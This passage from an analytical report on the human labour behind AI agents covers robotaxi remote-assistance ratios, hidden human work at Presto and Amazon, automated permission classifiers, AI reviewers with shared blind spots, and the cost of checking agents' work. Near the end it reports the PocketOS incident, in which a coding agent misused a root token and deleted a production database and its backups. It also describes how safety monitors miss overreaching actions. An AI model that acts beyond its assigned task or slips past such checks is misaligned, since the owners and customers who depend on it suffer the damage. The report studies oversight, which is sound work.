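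The number of requests overstates how much help the cars need. Waymo's cars may send requests for advice even when they could continue without it, and the company says the cars resolve the vast majority of these requests themselves before an assistant answers.

But the advice can matter a great deal. The companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would reject unsafe suggestions. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, cites a federal investigation that casts doubt on this. The investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

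Markey asked seven companies how often their human assistants step in, and all seven refused to say. So staffing is the best public evidence of how much help the cars need.

### Vehicles per assistant

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant.

Many of those vehicles are parked or charging at any moment. Waymo's fleet drove just over four million miles a week. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, about 1,190 were moving at a typical moment, or 17 per assistant.

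With 70 assistants on duty at all times, Waymo uses 11,760 hours of their work a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of its 400,000 weekly rides. This includes the time assistants spend waiting for requests, so the help itself takes less. A human driver averaging 20 miles an hour would need about half an hour per ride, including the driving between passengers.

In 2023, Cruise, then owned by General Motors, suspended its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The New York Times then reported that workers had to assist Cruise's cars every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise replied that a car started a remote session every four to five miles, that these sessions took up 2% to 4% of driving time, and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The fan-out formula gives 25 to 50 cars per assistant for sessions that take up 2% to 4% of driving time. Cruise's lower ratio left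 some assistants free in case several cars needed help at once.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark intersections that the human assistants fell behind. Some cars blocked traffic while they waited. Cars usually need help for unrelated reasons, but a blackout affects them all at once, so a company that staffs for an average day will have too few assistants when one happens.

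In China, regulation partly determined how many remote operators robotaxis had. Regulators long required about one for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, because of concerns about safety and taxi drivers' jobs. Baidu's Apollo Go reportedly ran at about that ratio when its driverless taxis became common in Wuhan in 2024. Regulators have since loosened the requirement, and Baidu's rival Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that one assistant could monitor up to 20 vehicles. That is almost seven times as many vehicles per person as under the old rule, but the cars may not have improved that much, since the old rule could have required more operators than the cars needed.

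Delivery robots in Seoul come closest to a before-and-after comparison. The food delivery platform Baemin began using four robots in February 2025 and needed an operator for every two or three. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that one operator can now oversee more than 20, about the size of the whole fleet. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of the initial rate.

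However, Baemin's operators also used to monitor every robot continuously, and now the system gives them a task only when a robot needs help. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) draws the same distinction between continuous monitoring and responding to alerts. The robots' monthly distance has grown more than 100-fold. If deliveries grew about as much, total interventions rose roughly twelvefold, yet one operator can now handle them. The first operators must have spent most of their time watching robots that didn't need help.

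The 99.2% in the headline is also a share of distance, not of trips. A robot that needed help with one 10-meter crossing on every 1,250-meter trip would get the same score, even though it never completed a trip without help.

| Operator | Date | Vehicles or robots per remote worker | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese robotaxis | Until rules loosened | About 3 | Legal limit |
| Cruise | 2023 | 15–20 | Driverless cars per assistant |
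| Pony.ai | 2025 | Up to 20 | Number one assistant can monitor |
| Waymo | February 2026 | 43 | Whole fleet divided by assistants on duty |
| Baemin | December 2026 | More than 20 | Number one operator can oversee |

The figures behind the rise from 3 to 43 count different things, so the rise doesn't measure progress. Waymo's ratio of 17 moving cars per assistant is about the same as Cruise's 2023 ratio. Waymo says better software has "materially reduced" requests per mile, but it gives no numbers. Motional, another of the seven companies, says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. If its other kinds of request stayed as common as before, the total fell by almost 90%, but Motional didn't publish totals.

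Waymo's growth will provide a better test. Its fleet had reached about 4,000 vehicles by October 2026, and the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At February's ratio, 20,000 vehicles would need about 470 assistants on duty. If Waymo manages with 200, each will cover 100 vehicles.

### Roadside crews, cleaners and engineers

Waymo employs more assistants than the 70 on duty. Keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so 70 seats would take about 294 people, before allowing for breaks and holidays. That works out to about ten vehicles per assistant employed, compared with 43 per assistant on duty.

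Waymo also told Markey that its assistants are a relatively small part of the staff who support the fleet. Others repair, charge and clean the cars, guard the depots and test the technology. In Atlanta, the company has paid DoorDash couriers to close doors that passengers left open.

Cruise had 15 to 20 cars per assistant, but The New York Times reported that it had 1.5 operations workers for every car, or about two-thirds of a car per worker. This is probably close to the worst case, because a young company with a few hundred cars needs many people whom it would not have to hire again for the next few hundred.

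*Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) gives a more careful estimate, based on observations of robotaxi services and interviews with 27 experts. In its model, replacing traditional taxis with robotaxis eliminates 57% to 76% of frontline jobs, so each remaining worker supports 2.3 to 4.2 times as much service as before. That is a large saving, but far smaller than 43 cars per assistant would suggest. The model predates today's larger fleets, but Kaplan and her co-authors also found that companies reach economies of scale fairly quickly, so growth alone may not reduce the number of workers per car much further.

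Some of the remaining jobs consist of work that taxi drivers used to do on the side. *Shifting, Not Shrinking* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023) argued that automation had transformed the operator's role in taxi services rather than eliminating it. Salvador (2026) reports in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* that the same three researchers have since found that companies spread some of the old tasks across several roles, combine others into a new or larger job, and create new roles to support the automation. For example, a taxi driver notices when a passenger has spilled a drink, while at Waymo a remote assistant may check whether the car is clean and someone at a depot cleans it.

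Supervision labor includes the work of remote assistants and the crews who recover stuck cars. It also includes keeping maps current, because the cars need that for as long as they drive. Baemin, however, now updates its maps with data from its robots' own deliveries. Cleaning a car doesn't count, since every taxi needs it, and charging and ordinary repair don't count either. Nor does the work of engineers who develop the driving software, just as training an AI model doesn't count. A company could therefore have very little supervision labor per ride and still employ thousands of people.

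A larger fleet may also need more staff even if the number of staff per vehicle stays the same. Pony.ai's chief executive, James Peng, expected its fleet to grow from about 1,000 vehicles at the end of 2025 to more than 3,000 in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Pony AI Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In KrASIA's *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company’s path in autonomous driving*, he predicts that the number of staff per vehicle will not rise significantly. If it stays the same, Pony.ai will need about three times as many staff for the larger fleet.

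### The crews behind military drones

Removing the person from a machine doesn't necessarily save labor. In 2011 the Los Angeles Times reported that, according to the US Air Force, it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours and 300 for the larger Global Hawk. An F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 people per mission.

A pilot and a sensor operator controlled the Predator from the ground, and fresh crews replaced them during long flights. Other people launched and repaired the aircraft, and many more studied the video it sent back.

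The comparison with the F-16 is somewhat unfair, because a fighter's mission usually lasts a few hours. Many of the drone's staff also did work that a fighter would never have required, such as watching a road for a whole day. The Air Force used drones to keep pilots out of danger and stay in the air longer, and accepted a larger crew in return.

### Presto and Just Walk Out

Military planners knew how many people their drones needed. Customers and investors may not, especially when the helpers work far away.

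Presto Automation advertised that its voice system for drive-through restaurants could take more than 95% of orders without human intervention. In late 2023, Bloomberg reported, based on the company's regulatory filings, that workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. Presto changed its wording to specify that restaurant staff did not have to intervene. With that change, both figures could be true, because the 70% referred to help from workers outside the restaurants.

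Presto said that the remote workers helped keep orders accurate and that it was developing a version that didn't need them. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the company had misled investors and that the vast majority of orders had required human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops let customers take goods and leave without checking out, using cameras and sensors to work out what to charge. In 2024 The Information reported that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on the system, and that in 2022 they had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales, compared with an internal target of 50 per 1,000.

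Amazon called this inaccurate. It said its workers mainly labeled video to improve the software and checked only a small minority of purchases where the system could not determine what a customer had taken. The dispute is partly about what the workers were doing, because correcting a customer's bill counts as supervision labor while labeling video to train a model doesn't. Amazon didn't publish how many bills the workers corrected, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

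Customers of either service could not tell when a human had helped. A remote worker could correct an order while the customer was still talking, or a bill after the customer had gone home. The restaurant or shop saved labor at the counter, but some of the work moved to people it did not employ. A company that buys an agent as a finished service could also struggle to find out how much human work is behind it.

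### Where the law requires a person

Companies can't staff below a legal minimum, however good their machines become. China's old limit of about three robotaxis per operator would have applied even if the cars had never needed help. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving also requires a human technical supervisor who can switch off a vehicle remotely and approve maneuvers, but it doesn't set a number of vehicles per person. California sets training requirements for the people who assist driverless cars. The US has no federal standards for remote assistance, which is one reason companies' practices differ so much. Waymo, for example, is the only one of the seven companies to use assistants overseas.

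Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, avoid relying on it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. Employers who use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

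Article 14 doesn't require one person per system or continuous watching. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The oversight rules cover software that screens job applicants, for example, but don't apply directly to robotaxis, which the EU regulates through its vehicle approval rules.

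These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Some employers may already provide this oversight to limit their liability.

Legal minimums make staffing ratios harder to interpret. If a company has one operator for every three cars because the law requires it, the ratio doesn't measure how often the cars need help. If the government relaxes the rule, the ratio can change suddenly even though the software is the same.

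### How far driving predicts office work

Driving is easier to supervise than most office work. A robotaxi does one kind of job thousands of times a day. It can often detect when it needs help, and it can usually stop somewhere safe. The human assistant can understand the problem from a few camera views and answer in seconds. When the passenger arrives, the company knows the trip succeeded, and nobody has to review the route.

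Much office work has no such clear sign of success, so a person has to check the result. If someone had to spend three minutes checking each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides after it ended, the checks would take 20,000 hours a week, or another 119 people on duty at all times. The ratio would fall from 43 vehicles per person to 16, even though the cars drove just as well.

Office agents have some advantages over robotaxis, though. A car that stops in traffic needs an answer immediately, so the company has to pay assistants to be on standby. A coding agent can usually wait until its supervisor is free, and it needs no depot or roadside crew.

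Robotaxi companies can also send a request to any available trained assistant, whereas an office agent often needs a particular person, such as the developer who knows why the trading system was built in an unusual way. If that developer is busy, it doesn't help that other employees are free.

The office jobs most like robotaxi driving are therefore narrow, repetitive ones in which the agent reliably notices trouble and any trained worker can take over, such as handling simple customer service requests or matching standard invoices. In those jobs, a company could reasonably hope for as many agents per human helper as robotaxi services have cars. That ratio is a poor guide for agents that take on a different project every day, because most of the human time may go into deciding what to ask for and checking the result.

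## How much of the supervising software can take over

People may have less supervising to do even if agents don't improve, because other software can do part of it. Software can approve commands, find answers to an agent's questions, keep track of several agents and review finished work, though it does some of these jobs much better than others.

### Approving commands

A sandbox is a sealed-off area of a computer where an agent can reach only the files and websites its user has allowed. The agent can run commands freely inside it and needs permission only to go further. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced two sandboxing features for Claude Code and reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal testing. But somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new tool, which offsets part of the work saved.

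An automatic permission check judges each action separately. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such check. The agent can read files and edit its own project without a check, since a developer can review those edits later. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to a classifier, an AI model that compares the action with what the user asked for. A quick first pass flags any action that might be harmful, and a slower second pass reconsiders those actions. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

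Adding the second pass prevents many interruptions but lets more mistakes through. On 10,000 real actions, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two together blocked 0.4%. But the two together let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the first pass alone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

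People seem to catch far fewer dangerous commands than the automatic check does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check caught 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is the best evidence so far of approval fatigue. However, they weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files are at risk.

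Neither study measured the human time saved, which may be small. If a developer gets 100 prompts a day and spends five seconds on each, cutting them by 84% saves seven minutes a day. The larger benefit is that the agent can keep working while its user is in a meeting. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted automatic checks completed about 25% more pull requests, but these customers chose to adopt the checks and may have differed from others in other ways. Companies can also save some of the work of maintaining lists of approved commands by hand. An engineering manager at Garner Health, which gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, describes this work as tedious in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

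Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans they are shown. Their attention therefore seems much more useful for reviewing plans than for reviewing individual commands.

### Asking questions

An agent can sometimes answer its own question by searching old emails, records or code. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent lacks one piece of information and can search for it, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it.

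Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, because the answer may not be in the records. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain it, and each search would then find it half the time, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 21%, and after five it is about 2%, so at some point the agent should give up and ask.

An agent that needs information may do better to ask a person immediately if it has other work to do while it waits, even though searching first might spare the person an interruption. Suppose an agent is comparing suppliers for a manager who has not said how late the delivery can be. If it still has to calculate each supplier's total price, it can ask and then do the calculation while it waits. If it has nothing else to do, it should look through old orders first rather than waste time waiting.

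In the example below, the agent has one period of other work left. There is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and one search is enough to find out. The manager is available half the time. A period of delay, an interruption and an answer each carry a penalty of 1, and a search carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent that asks at once can still search while the manager is busy, and withdraw its question if it finds the answer.

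| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if the manager is busy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the manager has to answer | 50% | 75% |
| Average time to finish | 2.5 periods | 1.75 periods |
| Average total cost | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| Average total cost if interruptions and answers cost twice as much | 4.60 | 5.30 |

Asking at once is slightly better overall, though it takes more of the manager's time. A company that judged its agents by how rarely they asked would have them search first, which is slower. The last row shows that the choice depends on the value of the manager's attention. If interruptions and answers were weighted twice as heavily, the agent should search first.

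With several agents, each answer also delays the other waiting agents. Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty to each question for the delay it causes. Suppose two agents can do nothing more without an answer, and the person is available half the time. Each period of delay means a loss of 4 for one agent and 1 for the other. The person should answer the more urgent question first. The other agent then waits two periods longer on average, so sharing the person adds a loss of 2.

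Urgency alone can't determine the order in which a person should answer agents' questions, though. Suppose one agent has an urgent question that the records probably answer, and another has a less urgent question that they probably don't. With only these two, the person should answer the urgent question first. If a third agent arrives with a question that only the person can answer, the person should instead start with the less urgent question while the first agent searches the records, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for the third agent.

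Wang and colleagues tested a policy based on these charges in 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks. Its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. Most of this gain came from weighing each agent's options sensibly. Adding the charges to a policy that already did this but ignored the delay to other agents lowered the cost by only 1.1%, and the number of questions the person answered per case fell from 2.67 to 2.53. The cost reduction grew to 12% with 48 tasks.

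The effect on real people is unknown because a script played the manager when AI agents carried out purchasing tasks under the policy. The model assumes that searches never return a wrong answer and that agents never guess, although wrong guesses create repair work. Records also can't settle a choice that the user hasn't made yet.

### Keeping track of parallel agents

A developer running three agents has to remember what each is doing, notice when one gets stuck and keep them from editing the same file. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Microsoft to help with this. The tool suggests which tasks can run at the same time and which should wait, keeps a summary of each agent's session, and shows on a dashboard which agents are working, finished or waiting for an answer.

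Sixteen of the company's researchers and engineers tried it. Each had 20 minutes for six small tasks on one software project and another 20 minutes for six on a second. They used ParallelPilot for one project and only GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, for the other. The order, and which tool went with which project, varied between participants.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
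|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Minutes spent | 16.3 | 13.8 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

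The 63% rise in tasks per minute is large and may be an underestimate, because 14 of the 16 people finished all six tasks with ParallelPilot and had nothing left to do. The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. When asked which setup made the agents' work easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone.

Nobody had to review code in this study. Judging by the averages, human time per task fell from 3.9 minutes to 2.4, or 38%. If each task had also needed six minutes of review, the total would have fallen from 9.9 minutes to 8.4, or only 15%. A dashboard therefore saves the largest share of time when checking is quick.

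Letting software track the agents may also make checking harder. Some participants said that doing the tracking themselves had helped them remember what each agent was doing, and one reported "not thinking as hard" with ParallelPilot. Long and colleagues suggest that such tools should let users move easily from a summary to the code and decisions behind it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Automatic checking works best for mathematical proofs. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, so nobody has to read the proof to check it.

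In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave occasional instructions, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon." Reading the result at two seconds a line would take a person about three and a half years of full-time work. Mathematicians needed months to verify the original 129-page proof from 1995.

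The agents needed so little help partly because people had already solved the coordination problem. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues had built. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents used the tree to choose what to prove next. The 11 days don't include the time people spent building the platform.

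According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only one line of mathematics, the statement of the theorem. Afterwards, the team recompiled all 29,511 intermediate theorems and ran two outside checking tools. One confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement, and the other, an independent version of Lean's kernel, accepted every step.

The proof still needs upkeep, and people can't easily read or reuse it. When the team moved it to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 of its files needed individual repair. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem by hand, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalization. Buzzard is writing a general library for people to read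 and build on, so the result doesn't mean that agents cut five years of work to 11 days.

Axiom Math used more people for a longer proof, the roughly 15,000-page classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company gave its agents a plan of the proof to start from. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) names 31 contributors and describes a problem they found in a published argument and avoided by taking another route. Without the contributors' hours, we can't tell how much human time the 24 days required.

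Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. A reader can check this in a minute for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement fits on one line. The classification of finite simple groups takes longer, because the reader also has to check the definitions of the groups on the list, including 26 exceptional ones.

Another mismatch can arise when an AI translates a written proof into Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that the AI can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The paper found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. A theorem is still proved if its formal statement is right, whichever argument the Lean code uses, but anyone who wants to rely on the written argument has to check it separately.

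Few office tasks have a goal that can be stated in one line. Even for the trading bug, a developer first has to decide which orders count as duplicates.

### Tests and AI reviewers

Most software has no formal proof of correctness, so developers rely on tests and reviewers, both of which can be wrong. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare practice where coding agents wrote the scheduling, payroll and note-taking software. The woman in charge had no training in software engineering and could not have reviewed the code herself.

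She described each feature and approved the agent's approach before it wrote anything. The finished change had to pass the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the original conversation. She tried the feature in a private copy of the system before releasing it. Other agents occasionally audited larger parts of the software for problems the usual reviews had missed. When a problem proved real, an agent fixed it, looked for similar ones and, where appropriate, added a test.

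The checks that accumulated this way were fairly broad. Ferris and Bonilla compared them with four outside security references that nobody had consulted when creating them, and the checks covered 69 of the 84 items. Coverage doesn't prove the software was secure, and the study didn't measure how many bugs the reviewing agents found or how much time they saved.

It does document how the checks themselves failed. Backup monitors confirmed that certain steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting an error. One report's pass rate counted only the checks that returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks had failed to run and 76 of the rest had passed, the report would have shown 95%. In the most serious incident, a monitor classified a long-running job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the business.

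The woman in charge could easily see whether a scheduling page worked, but for backups she depended on what the software reported. Automatic review had therefore replaced some code reading with finding out whether the checks had run and what they had measured. She did not trust a test just because it passed, so the project deliberately recreated old failures and confirmed that the tests caught them.

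### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer misses 20 of those. If a second reviewer also misses a fifth of mistakes, independently of the first, four remain. If it instead misses four-fifths of the mistakes the first one missed, 16 remain. When reviewers miss so many of the same mistakes, adding more of them saves little human checking.

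There is good evidence that AI models' errors overlap. In 2025, Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the more accurate models made similar errors even across companies. Those models are now old and were answering questions rather than reviewing code, so the exact figure may not apply to today's AI reviewers.

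The problem also occurs outside AI. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that different people had written separately, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests that people and AI also tend to miss the same dangerous commands. The testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the automatic check caught, but only 5% of those it missed (six of 116). They would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their errors had been independent of the check's. Requiring both the testers and the check to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0%, with the check alone, to 89.6%.

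Even so, copies of one model don't always make the same mistakes. During the Fermat project, Claude agents checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early. One reviewer argued that a statement was true, but another agent found a counterexample by calculating a specific case. On the last day, an agent objected to a statement that a second agent had approved, and the second agent found its own error. Claude chose most of the excerpts that Anthropic published from the project, so we can't use these examples to estimate how often reviewers missed errors. But they suggest that a reviewer that uses a different method can help even if the model is the same.

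Using different models may help further. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the healthcare project's ordinary reviewers came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code and could miss the same problems. For difficult decisions, the project asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same question separately, but Ferris and Bonilla didn't measure whether this mixed group caught more problems. Somebody also has to read the answers and decide what to do when they disagree, so this saves the most time if people reserve it for a few important decisions.

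Independent tests are a stronger remedy because they don't rely on another model's opinion of the code. An AI that sees faulty code while writing tests may build the fault into them, and Ferris and Bonilla cite research in which incorrect code made AI-written tests worse at finding bugs. Testing the trading fix by replaying real orders avoids this problem, because the correct results come from what customers requested, not from the code. People still have to spend time collecting those orders and settling unclear cases.

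## What an agent's work costs once supervision is counted

Somebody has to pay for the supervision that software cannot take over, so an agent's price is only part of what its work costs. The full cost of an accepted result is:

cost = agent's fee + briefing + checking + (chance of failure × cost of redoing the work) + (chance of an undetected error × the damage it causes) + a share of setup and meta-work

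*The Last Human Gate* (2026) makes a similar calculation in hours for companies that automate their approval processes. It adds up the time people spend on exceptions, ordinary review and rework, and compares the total with how long the work took before automation. It warns that an agent's success rate "cannot be read as the percentage of human labor removed."

### A task that takes an expert an hour

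An expert does a task in 60 minutes at $1 a minute. An agent can attempt it for $2. The expert spends five minutes briefing the agent and ten checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result is wrong. For now, the expert catches every mistake and setup costs nothing.

| Agent's success rate | Fee, briefing and checking | Average cost of redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $17 | $60 | $77 |
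| About 28% | $17 | $43 | $60 |
| 50% | $17 | $30 | $47 |
| 80% | $17 | $12 | $29 |
| 95% | $17 | $3 | $20 |
| 100% | $17 | $0 | $17 |

The agent's fee is $2, compared with $60 for the expert to do the work. At a 95% success rate, using the agent costs $20 in total, of which $18 pays for the expert's time. Even a perfect agent would cost $17 if the expert still spent ten minutes checking its work. The agent saves money if it succeeds more than about 28% of the time.

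An agent that never gets the task quite right can still be worth using, because repairing a result is often quicker than starting again. In this example, the agent saves money as long as the average repair takes less than 43 minutes. If a colleague would have spent ten minutes checking the expert's own work, doing the task by hand costs $70, and checking is no longer an extra cost of using the agent.

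Ten hours of setup and upkeep a month would add $12 to each of 50 tasks, but only 60 cents to each of 1,000.

### How long to spend checking

Once an agent is fairly reliable, checking its work is the largest cost. At a 95% success rate, the total cost is $12 if the check takes two minutes and $40 if it takes 30, and using the agent saves no money if the check takes 50.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food-aid payments in which AI flagged possible errors and a person spent five minutes checking each flag, right or wrong. Halving or doubling that time changed what the reviews cost but not which errors they could correct. When reviewers relied only on the flags, the cost was proportional to the time per flag. Ordinary review alone cost much more than ordinary review combined with flags, a median of 2.8 times as much when ordinary checks succeeded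 80% of the time.

The check doesn't have to stay the same length as the agent improves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn up a mistake. The best time to spend on it is:

checking time = *κ* × ln(*q* ÷ *q*†), where *q*† = *κ* ÷ (damage − repair cost)

Here *q* is the AI's error rate, *κ* is the average time it takes to find a mistake when there is one, and *q*† is the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. In Lijo's example, finding a mistake takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it adds 600 minutes of work later. Checking is then worthwhile if the AI is wrong more than 0.85% of the time. The best check lasts about 12 minutes for an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, and less than a minute for one that is wrong 1% of the time.

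In both cases, 0.85% of the results still contain a mistake after the check, because the worker stops searching when another minute is no longer worth it. In this model, a better AI therefore saves time but doesn't improve quality until it is so good that people stop checking it. The exact rule depends on the shape of the search curve, but the model is a good reason to expect the $17 floor to fall as agents improve.

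Supervision can safely be reduced only if people know how often the agent is wrong. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs for wrong figures. Thirty percent of the briefs contained a mistake. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer caught every mistake. When they put the rate at 3%, it checked much less and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. Based on the times given in the instructions, checking less saved 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed mistakes. The reviewer was a single AI model, so the experiment doesn't measure how people would behave.

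### Errors that the check misses

In practice, an expert's check misses some errors. If a ten-minute check catches four out of five wrong results, an agent with a 95% success rate costs $19.40 plus 1% of the average cost of an undetected error. If that error costs $500 to fix, the total is $24.40. The saving disappears if the average undetected error costs more than about $4,060, or about $835 if the agent succeeds only 80% of the time.

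These limits assume the expert never makes such errors. If the expert does, only the additional errors count against the agent. Lijo calculates the limit for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task they had chosen because GPT-4, a 2023 model, did it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but produced about 25 more wrong answers per 100 tasks, so it was worth using only if a wrong answer led to less than 47 minutes of extra work later, and most wrong answers given to a consulting client would lead to more.

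### Checking everything or only a sample

The next table shows the total cost per task for the agent with a 95% success rate, if the check still catches four out of five errors:

| | Each undetected error costs $100 | Each undetected error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything | $20.40 | $29.40 |
| Check one result in ten | $12.84 | $54.24 |
| Check nothing | $12.00 | $57.00 |

Having the expert check a sample is cheaper than having them check everything only when an error costs less than $310. If the agent is wrong just 1% of the time, that threshold rises to $1,310.

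When errors are cheap, checking nothing costs even less than checking a sample. But a company that checks nothing won't notice if the agent gets worse, and 84 cents per task is a reasonable price for finding out.

A company also needs evidence before it stops checking everything. Under Lijo's rule, it should first check about 3 ÷ *q*† results in a row without finding a mistake. If an error costs $1,310, that means checking about 300 results, which takes about $3,000 of the expert's time. The company would have spent that anyway if it checked everything at the start, so the evidence costs little extra.

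### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Rare disasters are the hardest part of the cost to estimate. In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles, along with the backups stored beside it. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and that it needed only a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

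The agent was supposed to do a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it misused a root token, a credential with unrestricted access. Accounts of the lasting damage differ. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, while a press report in the AI Incident Database (2026) says the incident ended well, thanks to Railway's help.

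If such a deletion costs a company $100,000 and happens once in 100,000 tasks, it adds $1 to the average cost of a task. If it happens once in 2,500 tasks, it adds $40, which is as much as the agent with a 95% success rate saves. By Lijo's rule, a company would need about 7,500 tasks without such a deletion to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 2,500. Many small companies will never run that many similar tasks, so they can't learn from their own experience whether the agent is worth using.

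The damage to PocketOS took nine seconds, so checking the finished work would not have helped. A credential that couldn't reach the live database would have prevented it, and backups stored elsewhere would have limited it. Both are setup costs that are small per task. The rental companies also bore part of the damage, though they had no say in how PocketOS used its agent.

### Why cheaper models change little

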